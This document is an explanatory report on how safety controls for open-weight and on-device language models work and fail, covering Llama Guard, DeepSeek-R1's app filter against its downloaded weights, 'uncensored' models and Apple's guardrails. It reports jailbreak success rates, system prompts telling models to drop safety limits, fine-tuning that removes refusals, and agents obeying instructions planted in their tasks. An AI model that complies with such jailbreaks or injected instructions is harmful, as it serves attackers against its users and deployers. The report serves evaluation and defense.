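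Once the Llama weights were public, Meta could do little beyond publishing safety tools. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta cannot see a Llama model's inputs or outputs after someone downloads it. Llama 3 users agree to the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, but Meta has no logs to check for violations, so it has to rely on others to report them.

On its *Llama Protections* page, Meta recommends that deployers check all model inputs and outputs against rules suited to the product and its audience. It also recommends combining several tools, because no single guardrail prevents every risk. The 2024 guide adds that deployers should write a content policy, have people try to break the finished product, and give users a way to report bad answers.

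### Llama Guard, a filter made from a language model

Meta released its main filter, Llama Guard, in December 2023 as part of a set of safety tools called Purple Llama. For Llama 2, Meta had earlier offered a written guide that critics considered insufficient, according to Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023).

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, to classify text instead of chatting. For each check, the deployer's software sends the filter a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates. Each verdict is a single token, so its probability can serve as the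 score that the deployer compares with a threshold:

$$s = P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{categories, instruction, conversation})$$

The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, suicide and self-harm, and other criminal planning. The illegal weapons category covered chemical and biological weapons as well as guns. For training data, the researchers took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for its research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, and Meta's red team (staff who attack models to find their faults) labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and answers. Training on three quarters of these took 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics chips, so many companies could afford to repeat it with their own rules.

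Meta's researchers also trained Llama Guard to follow an edited list of categories. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". A deployer can therefore switch off a whole category by deleting it from the list, as a crime-fiction site might need to do.

Inan and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter that guessed at random would score roughly the share of harmful texts in the test, about 0.48 for the messages in Meta's data and 0.53 for the answers.

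| Test data | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective (a tool for moderating online comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, model answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The first two rows favor Llama Guard because Meta's red team labelled its training and test data by the same rules. The other tools follow different rules, and Perspective has no category for weapons. On data from other sources, Llama Guard performed about as well as OpenAI's tool, and none of the three did well on ToxicChat. The results for rare categories are also uncertain. Meta's collection had only 89 messages about self-harm, so the quarter set aside for testing would have had about 22.

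Llama Guard adapts well, though. Adding two to four examples per category to its instructions raised its score on OpenAI's data from 0.847 to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's own tool. After further training on a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, it did about as well as a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

Nobody in these tests was trying to defeat Llama Guard in particular, whereas Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers. Inan and colleagues warned that carefully written text might bypass the filter or change its classifications, and they gave no guarantees for languages other than English. Publishing the filter also helps attackers, because someone who wants to misuse a product protected by Llama Guard can download the same filter and practise against it in private, unless the deployer has retrained its copy.

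Meta released Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It handles several languages and uses a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Meta also released two other filters at the same time. Prompt Guard screens for prompt injection, which is text containing instructions meant to hijack a model, and Code Shield screens for insecure program code. Meta announced another update to Llama Guard on the *Responsible Use Guide* page for Llama 4.

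### Training a safety prompt into the weights

Llama Guard is a separate, optional download. But a developer can train the effect of some runtime controls into the model itself, as Meta did with Llama 2.

A safety prompt is the simplest runtime control to move into the weights. In safety context distillation, the developer puts a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a request that might draw a harmful answer. The model usually answers more carefully than it otherwise would. The developer then removes the sentence and fine-tunes the model to give the careful answer to the request alone.

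Write $s$ for the safety prompt, $x$ for the request, $p_0$ for the model before this training and $p_\theta$ for the model during it. The developer draws answers $y$ from $p_0(y|s,x)$ and minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$. Apart from a constant that does not depend on $\theta$, this average equals

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot|s,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

which is smallest when $p_\theta(y|x) = p_0(y|s,x)$. If the training succeeds completely, the new model behaves without the safety prompt as the old one did with it. A weight holder who leaves the system message blank gets the effect anyway.

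The formula also shows the method's limits. It covers only the requests in the training set, and the developer has to hope the model behaves similarly on others. The new model is no safer than the old one was with the prompt. It also learns any harmful answers the old model gave despite the safety prompt, unless the developer screens them out first. The prompt's faults also become harder to fix. An operator who finds that a safety prompt makes a chatbot refuse harmless medical questions can rewrite the prompt in minutes, but correcting the same habit in the weights takes more training and a new release.

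### Training a model to imitate its own best answers

The effect of reranking can similarly be trained into the weights. In rejection sampling, which Meta also used on Llama 2, the developer runs best-of-n on a set of training requests and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers. The reward model is needed only during training, so a deployer gets some of the benefit of best-of-n while generating a single answer.

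Best-of-n changes the model's probabilities in a way that another model can learn. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one answer drawn from the bare model $p$ scores no higher than $y$. If there are many possible answers and ties are rare, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

$$p_n(y|x) \approx n\,p(y|x)\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

With $n = 4$, the very best answers become four times as likely as before. An answer of median quality becomes half as likely, and one at the tenth percentile falls to 0.4% of its former probability.

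In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained models to match this distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winners minimises the KL divergence from $p_n$ to the model, which mostly penalises the model for neglecting answers that best-of-n would give. Sessa and colleagues added the reverse divergence, which penalises the model for giving answers that best-of-n would avoid.

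The added term is useful for safety because it pushes harder against the remaining harmful answers. In an invented example, best-of-n gives harmful answers 0.8% of the time and the model in training still gives them 5% of the time. Counting only whether an answer is harmful, the ordinary penalty is about 0.028 and the added one about 0.050. Sessa and colleagues tested general quality rather than safety specifically, and reported that Google's Gemma models did better on several benchmarks with this method than with other ways of training on human preferences.

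Their method also saves computation by training the model to match best-of-n applied to a recent copy of itself, then replacing that copy with a newer one. If a model has perfectly learned best-of-2, taking the better of two of its answers amounts to best-of-4, because $(F^2)^2 = F^4$. After five perfect rounds, the model would match best-of-32, even though training never compared more than two answers at a time.

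The transfer mainly loses the check on each answer before the user sees it. A reranker scores answers to the user's actual request, but a distilled model has only learned from training requests and answers new ones with no reranker to score its answers. If unusual wording brings the rate of harmful answers back up to 30%, users of the distilled model get harmful answers 30% of the time, while the perfect best-of-4 reranker in the earlier example would have cut that to 0.8%.

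As with a distilled safety prompt, the operator also can no longer adjust the control quickly. The reward model's mistakes are trained into the weights, and the effective $n$ is fixed at whatever the training achieved.

Meta still trains safeguards into the weights. It trained Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight open model from August 2026, on curated examples of safe behaviour and with reinforcement learning that penalised breaches of its policies, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the hosting company DeepInfra's copy of the model card. Meta also used synthetic data to teach the model to recognise sensitive information and share as little of it as possible.

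### What people run on their own machines

It is hard to find out whether deployers use the optional tools because so much of the models' use happens on private computers, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains. There seems to be no good public count of Llama Guard's users. Researchers have instead studied publicly accessible servers and modified models posted for download.

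SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys on *Silent Brothers* (January 2026). They searched for computers running Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

Over 293 days, they found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. *Ollama Drama*, an earlier survey by Censys, had found about 10,600, of which 1,500 answered a test question. The difference is a poor measure of growth because the later figure counts every host that appeared at any point in the 293 days. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, and some may have been the same machine with a new internet address. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity.

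Llama was the most common model family, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. Just over 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other software, so a stranger who takes over one of these hosts may be able to do more than generate text.

At least 201 hosts, about one in 870, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt telling the model to drop its safety limits. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could read a prompt only if the server revealed it. The other hosts were not necessarily running filters, and SentinelLABS did not report how many were.

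The sample also leaves out everyone who kept Ollama private and businesses that put a login in front of their models, so it probably overrepresents careless operators. Still, it suggests one way a well-meaning deployer could lose a filter by accident. If Llama Guard is part of the deployer's application, a stranger who connects directly to an exposed Ollama server gets the model without that filter.

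SentinelLABS also had trouble working out who was responsible for many of the machines. Depending on the method, it could not classify 16% to 19% of the hosts by network type. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server after a complaint, but often nobody has the same power over a computer in a private home.

Some people went further and changed the weights. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak" and found 8,608 models from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. Just over half came from Llama models. The total is higher than the 6,500 that Stokel-Walker counted in July 2026, probably because Sokhansanj searched for a wider range of words. One of them, "roleplay", would also catch models whose refusals are intact, while the search would have missed models with less obvious names.

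Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five originals. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the originals with 19.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers. Its grades matched Sokhansanj's on more than 99% of a sample of 300.

The original models ran without any filter, so 19.2% is roughly how often a request would succeed for someone who downloads a model and installs nothing else. The refusals trained into the models stopped about four in five requests. Only three of the 50 requests were jailbreak attempts, so the success rate would probably be higher for a user who kept rewording a request.

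The comparison has other weaknesses. The five original models were not matched one by one with the 20 modified ones. One original, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests tested Chinese political rules, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Few people outside China would call these requests dangerous. In January 2026, Sokhansanj published a two-page notice about the study in the same journal, and these figures are worth checking against it before relying on them.

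The modified models had about 43 million downloads in total. This count can include repeat downloads by the same person, such as a user who starts a new cloud machine. A single unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, so most people who download open models probably choose unmodified ones.

The top five accounts had 61% of the downloads of modified models, and the top 20 had 86%. This fits the warning by Tse and colleagues that a skilled group can remove a model's safeguards once for many unskilled users. The download figures don't show how many of those users are criminals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identifies the difficulty of finding such models at scale as the biggest obstacle to research on them.

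### The case for leaving filters to deployers

Most people who build on Llama are not attackers, and many have reasons to want a filter. Before Llama Guard, a bank with a customer-service chatbot could have used a moderation service from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. But according to Inan and colleagues, it would have had to send its customers' messages to another company and accept that company's rules. Llama Guard runs on the bank's own computers and follows rules that the bank can edit.

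The bank also knows its customers better than Meta does. In an example from Meta's guide, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works, and the content policy forbids helping with scams. A fraud-prevention service should answer in detail, while a shopping assistant loses little by declining. Any filter that stops more harmful text will also stop more harmless text, and the right balance differs between these two products.

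Llama Guard's original rules show why one setting cannot suit everybody. If a user expressed an intention to harm themselves, the rules counted any reply without links to health resources as a violation. That is sensible for a general chatbot but would hinder a program for training crisis counsellors. Anthropic had the same problem with Fable 5, whose strict classifiers sent harmless biology questions to an older model.

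A filter on Llama can bind users of an honest deployer's product as firmly as Anthropic's filters bind Claude's users. The bank's customers never receive the weights. They send messages to the bank's server, where the bank can block a request, keep a log or close an account. Meta's division of labour therefore deals reasonably well with accidents and with misuse by a product's own users, if the deployer makes the effort.

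It can also help against prompt injection, where the deployer and the user are both honest but the model reads a web page or email written by an attacker. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the version that runs on home computers, reports that attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time in one test of AI agents. Meta advises deployers to have a person confirm any action that cannot be undone. The deployer is the right party to arrange this because it knows which actions its product can take.

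The argument from defaults is weaker. People tend to keep the settings they are given, so a filter that is already on will usually stay on. Meta works with companies such as Amazon Web Services and Databricks to supply safety tools with Llama, and those companies' customers may well get a filter without looking for one.

Someone who downloads Muse Glimmer at home does not get a safety filter with it. The model card lists one-line commands for Ollama and several other programs, but these start only the model. The files Meta released include a component for reading images and another for generating text faster, but no filter. Meta "strongly" recommends adding guardrails. For common uses such as chatbots, it tested Muse Glimmer with filters on its input and output, so those results do not describe the model running alone. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, similarly notes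 that Llama 4's documented safety depends on the extra layers being present.

Running a filter at home also takes up memory on the graphics card. Muse Glimmer, with its image and speed components, uses about 20 GB of a 24 GB card. A filter the size of the first Llama Guard needs about 3.5 GB for its weights even when compressed to 4 bits per weight, which nearly fills the card. A home user with no customers to protect has little reason to add one.

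Hosting companies may not add a safety filter either. NVIDIA, which offers Muse Glimmer on its own service, makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model. The duty passes from Meta to the host to the user, and none of them checks whether a filter is running.

None of this restrains someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers. For that risk, Meta argues instead that Muse Glimmer isn't capable enough to make much difference. Meta found the model roughly level with others of its size on chemistry and biology, and weaker than larger open models that anyone can already download. On one laboratory test, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% and the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. On another, about laboratory protocols, the gap was much smaller, at 80.2% against 81.9%.

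This is a better answer to deliberate misuse than any optional filter because it still holds when the filter is removed. But it applies only to models weaker than those people can already get. Earlier in 2026, Meta declined to release the weights of its more capable Muse Spark because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. In August, Meta announced a plan to release the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026).

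Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the plan in a 6,500-word essay, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Critics replied that he was not fully reckoning with the risks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Zuckerberg's argument is a reason to accept some risk from malicious weight holders, and people can reasonably disagree about how much, but it does not reduce that risk. Meta exempted Muse Glimmer from its rules for frontier models, saying it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. It cannot claim this for Muse Spark 1.2, so its reassurance about Muse Glimmer does not apply to the newer model.

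## DeepSeek-R1: the hosted app and the downloaded model compared

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. People could talk to it through DeepSeek's app and website or download its 671 billion weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them. The app soon became the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was giving many people outside China their first experience of Chinese censorship.

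The hosted app and the downloaded model make a natural comparison because they have the same weights and differ only in the software around them. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek keeps changing its service, and the most detailed outside study of the app tested it while it was running a different DeepSeek model, V3.

Many of the controls on R1 concern politics rather than safety. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that Chinese rules require AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and to avoid content that may harm national security. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) use "global censorship" for refusals that most companies' models share, such as those about making weapons, and "local censorship" for refusals that reflect one developer's own policies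 or politics.

The distinction between political and safety filtering hardly affects the engineering, though it matters a great deal morally. DeepSeek's moderation software checks answers against eleven standards. One requires compliance with local policies and laws, and another forbids advice on making weapons or drugs. The same program applies both and can withdraw an answer that breaks either, so if downloading the weights removes the political filter, it also removes the safety filter. Political questions are also convenient for research because researchers can safely publish a historian's question about Tiananmen Square along with the full answer.

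### Moderation in the app

DeepSeek calls the software a risk control system and describes it in its paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If a word matches, it sends the question and answer to V3 along with the eleven standards. V3 writes a short analysis and lists any standards the answer breaks, and the system then decides whether to retract the exchange. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers work similarly, but they can stop an answer while Claude is still writing it.

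In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested how this blocking appeared to users. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions on sensitive subjects, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked each of the 240 versions five times on DeepSeek's service and on four other Chinese services. DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 at least once. About 62% of its blocks came after the answer had begun to arrive, and in some of these cases the user saw text appear and then vanish. The question "Who is the leader of China?" triggered such blocks because the model's answer contained the name Xi Jinping.

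Blocks that cut off an answer midway were inconsistent. Across the five services, 349 questions had an answer cut off at least once, but only 29 had it cut off in all five attempts, probably because a model words its answer differently each time. DeepSeek also blocked some questions before any answer began, and it blocked those questions on every attempt.

By the time DeepSeek withdrew an answer, the user's computer had often received nearly all of it. The filter could clear the screen, but anyone who had recorded the traffic still had the text. Such a filter may be good enough for a company that wants to show a regulator it is enforcing the rules, but it would be a serious fault if the answer contained instructions for making a nerve agent.

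The filter's refusals were hard to tell from the model's own on screen, so Ablove and colleagues had to decrypt the traffic between the browser and DeepSeek's servers to separate them. In 36 responses, the model itself had written a stock refusal beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", and the filter had not acted.

The open versions of these models did not have the filters. Early users also noticed the difference. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, describes an app that deleted its own answers and a user's local copy that repeated propaganda lines instead.

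The cleanest comparison for R1 itself comes from DeepSeek, which tested the model with and without the risk control system. It used 1,120 questions on 28 subjects, half in Chinese and half in English, then attached jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, a public safety test on which a higher score means a safer model.

| DeepSeek's tests of R1 | Without risk control | With risk control |
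|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Refusals of plain questions | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Refusals of jailbreaks | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| HarmBench safety score | 35.0 | 89.3 |

Someone who downloads R1 and adds no safety controls gets roughly the results in the middle column. The HarmBench gap is less serious than it looks, because R1 lost many of its points for reproducing copyrighted material such as song lyrics, but the jailbreak figures are harder to discount.

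The system cut unsafe answers to jailbreaks by 95% but unsafe answers to plain questions by only about two thirds. The keyword list may explain part of this. V3 reviews an exchange only if the question contains a listed word, and a long jailbreak is more likely to contain one. The results by subject fit this explanation. Unsafe answers fell by 77% on illegal activity, where questions have plenty of telltale words, and by 54% on discrimination, where they often have none. V3 is also instructed to watch for jailbreaks in particular.

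The system also removed some harmless answers. When it was on, the share of answers to the plain questions that GPT-4o judged safe and informative fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. These questions were all about sensitive subjects, so the loss in ordinary use was probably smaller.

DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar system, and it published V3's instructions for them to adapt. As with Llama Guard, nothing requires developers to do so.

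### What stayed in the download

R1 still censored political topics when people ran it on their own machines, because DeepSeek had also trained some of the censorship into the weights. Naseh and colleagues believe R1 was the first model to show this kind of censorship when run locally.

To study R1's censorship, the researchers drew up 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had vanished from the Chinese internet but were archived by the news site China Digital Times. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then removed any question that GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini-high or a Llama model treated as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030. Because the questions were selected this way, the set can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors.

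To measure how often R1 censored each topic, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign.

R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of the 10,030 cases. In the other 97.3%, it gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in all of these cases it left the reasoning blank. Slanted answers are arguably worse than refusals, because a reader who does not know the subject may not realise that anything is missing.

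The censorship trained into R1 varied by language and by type of request. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Some of the drop from 100% may come from how the questions were selected, because R1 had censored each one in English but might have answered some on a second try. But that can't explain why the rate fell so much further in Farsi than in Chinese. R1 showed no censorship when asked to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects. A keyword filter would probably have caught many of those requests, whereas the trained-in censorship depended on the user asking a direct question.

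Naseh and colleagues also got full answers to 97.86% of the questions through prompting alone, without touching the weights.

R1's training shaped its safety behavior less strongly than its answers on political topics. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, R1 without risk control gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. The lack of a risk control system in local copies, which DeepSeek blames for the greater exposure of open models, is only part of the explanation. V3, also without risk control, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the same jailbreaks, not far above the 30.4% for GPT-4o with whatever filters OpenAI was running. R1's own training must account for much of the difference between R1 and V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also found that R1 answered many unsafe requests harmfully. It reports that R1 had not undergone extensive safety training and gives some evidence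 that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.

DeepSeek's smaller models show how easily a trained-in behavior can be lost in distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six existing Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. These models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, probably because the examples contained very few censored answers.

Naseh and colleagues tested this by adding censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. Ten such answers led the model to censor 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and 30 led it to censor 95.5%. Its science and mathematics scores barely fell, but the censorship spread to some other political topics. Whoever trains a copy can therefore keep or remove this kind of behaviour with very little effort, and the same probably holds for simple safety refusals.

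### R1 1776: retraining the model to answer

A month after R1 came out, the AI search company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The company had a commercial reason for retraining it. According to eWeek, Perplexity's staff wrote that they could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with its bias and censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

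Naseh and colleagues report that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, compiled 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and used these to train R1 further. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and language models judged whether answers were evasive or sanitised. It also reports that R1 1776 performed on par with R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

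Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions and found no censored answers. For 600 of the questions, they also compared its answers with those they had got from the original R1 through prompting. Two OpenAI models judged the original R1's answer more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08.

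With 600 questions, these margins are too large to be chance. But the judges only chose the better of two answers, so the percentages don't show how often either model was wrong. They also don't show that R1 1776 is less accurate than R1 in ordinary use, where R1 would have given a stock answer to these questions.

Perplexity did all this without DeepSeek's help or permission. Naseh and colleagues considered the retraining out of reach for a university budget, but anyone can now download the result. Many people would regard R1 1776 as an improvement on the original, and the release of the weights made it possible. It also lets someone else fine-tune away refusals about weapons. The 10,030 questions do not test whether Perplexity's training also weakened R1's safety refusals, because the researchers had removed the dangerous ones.

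### What the US government tested

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. It compared them with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Opus 4 from Anthropic. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

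According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI tested downloaded weights on its own machines. This strengthens the political finding, because the slanted answers must have come from the weights rather than from DeepSeek's app. A business that runs the model on its own servers will get them too unless it retrains the model.

CAISI's jailbreak finding applies only to R1-0528 without a filter, and DeepSeek's app has one. CAISI's 94% is close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek measured for the original R1 without risk control. With risk control, DeepSeek measured 4.3%. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the models, questions and jailbreaks were different. Still, a test of the app might well have produced a much lower figure than 94%.

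The comparison with American models is also uneven. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as hosted services, so their results can reflect filters as well as training. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a downloaded DeepSeek model and a Claude subscription, because those are the systems it would use, but it is a poor way to judge which developer trained its model more carefully. The US Commerce Secretary used the report to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted, which makes it more important to know what CAISI measured.

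In November 2025, CAISI tested another Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and measured what share of party talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic, so an English-only evaluation would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with those from September. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI (2026)), but that evaluation covered only ability and cost, not safeguards or censorship.

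CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is much clearer about the set-up. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's own service. It warned that tests of that service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI tested safeguards as users would encounter them, with the American companies' filters on and none added to the downloaded GLM-5.2. To test ability, it used versions of the American models with those filters off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

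GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software but were not openly malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI tested only prompting, and someone who has the weights can also remove the refusals, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

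### Hosted results and local results

Alibaba's QwQ-32B shows how much a hosted model can differ from its downloaded version. Naseh and colleagues ran the downloaded model on their 10,030 questions and counted 13 clear refusals, but the same model was significantly stricter on Alibaba's website. Someone who had tested only the website would have concluded that Alibaba had trained heavy censorship into the model. The download results alone would also have misled testers, who would have expected very little censorship on the website.

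A model's ability carries over from the hosted app to the downloaded copy much better than its refusal rate, which can't be assumed to stay the same. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on a science test and a mathematics test to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint UK–US study, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Such a score should describe Kimi K3 wherever it runs, provided that no filter interfered with the test.

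Test results from the hosted service also go out of date. Ablove and colleagues noted that all five services they studied had changed since January 2025, so their count of 88 blocked questions applies only to DeepSeek's service in one week of March. A downloaded file stays the same, so a 2025 test of R1's weights still applies to any unmodified copy run with the same settings.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in its report on Chinese models that their behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A company can miss such differences by testing the wrong copy. If it approves R1 after trying DeepSeek's app and then installs the weights on its own servers, it has not tested the system it will use. DeepSeek's own figures put unsafe answers to jailbreaks at 4.3% for the app and 85.9% for the downloaded model. A company that rents R1 from a cloud provider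 also has to test that version, which may have the provider's filters or none.

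## Apple's on-device model: weights on the phone, controls in the operating system

A recent iPhone stores a language model's weights, but Apple decides which filters to run, whereas a company that installs DeepSeek-R1 on its own servers makes that decision itself. Apple's operating system loads the model, checks its inputs and outputs, and installs a new version when the phone updates. This gives Apple much of the control that Anthropic has over Claude, as long as the phone's owner can't copy the weights and run them with other software.

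### Three billion weights at two bits each

The on-device model described in Apple's technical report (2025) has about 3 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up about 6 GB, most of the memory in a phone. Apple compressed them to 2 bits each, or about 0.75 GB, apart from a few parts kept at higher precision.

Two bits can distinguish only four values, so the compression rounds every weight $W$ to one of four levels:

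$$\tilde W = s\,\big(\mathrm{clamp}(\lfloor W/s + z \rceil,\, q_{\min},\, q_{\max}) - z\big)$$

Here $s$ sets the spacing between levels, $z$ shifts them, the half-brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number, and the clamp sets out-of-range values to the nearest limit. Apple found training most stable with levels at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times $s$. With these levels and an $s$ of 0.02, a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.01. Apple simulated this rounding during training so the model could adjust to it.

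Compression still reduced the model's quality somewhat. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Neither test measures refusals, so the results don't show whether compression weakened the model's safety training. Researchers do worry about this, and *LiteLMGuard* (2025) proposes a phone filter to protect small models from weaknesses that compression introduces.

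Apple's safety training follows a list of sensitive subjects with 6 categories and 58 subcategories. The company filtered unsafe material out of the training data, trained the model on safe behaviour in several languages, and added safety examples when it specialised the model for particular features. The effects of these measures are in the weights, so any copy of the weights would include them.

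In 2026, Apple announced two successors that it built with Google. AFM 3 Core also has 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it runs only on Apple's most capable devices.

### What the guardrails check and who can relax them

Apps reach the model through the Foundation Models framework, which is part of Apple's operating systems. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, explains that the framework's guardrails check both inputs and outputs. Inputs include the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and the model's calls to other software. The output check serves partly to catch harmful answers to prompts that the input check missed. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error, and the developer has to decide what the app shows the user.

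The developer's instructions work as a safety prompt. Apple trained the model to rank them above the user's prompt, much as OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above user messages. Apple warns developers never to put a user's text into the instructions, because the model would then treat that text as if the developer had written it.

Apple leaves developers responsible for risks that a general filter would miss. In an example from the talk, an app that invents bagel flavours might suggest one with nuts, so the developer may need to add an allergy warning.

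Developers can also relax the guardrails. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee recommended a "permissive" setting for apps that summarise material such as news articles. The employee described it as turning the guardrails off, but added that the model might still refuse. The setting therefore removes a runtime control but leaves the safeguards trained into the model. The developer chooses the setting in the app's code, and users have no choice unless the developer offers one.

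The permissive setting has a limit that annoyed the developer of a snooker app, who described the problem in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. The guardrails blocked questions about the professional player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. The permissive setting fixed this for plain text. But the app needed answers in a fixed format with separate fields for a player's name, nationality and date of birth, and Apple keeps the default guardrails on for formatted answers. (Apple calls this feature guided generation. It resembles guided decoding in that it restricts the next token, but its purpose is to keep the answer in the right format, not to make it safer.)

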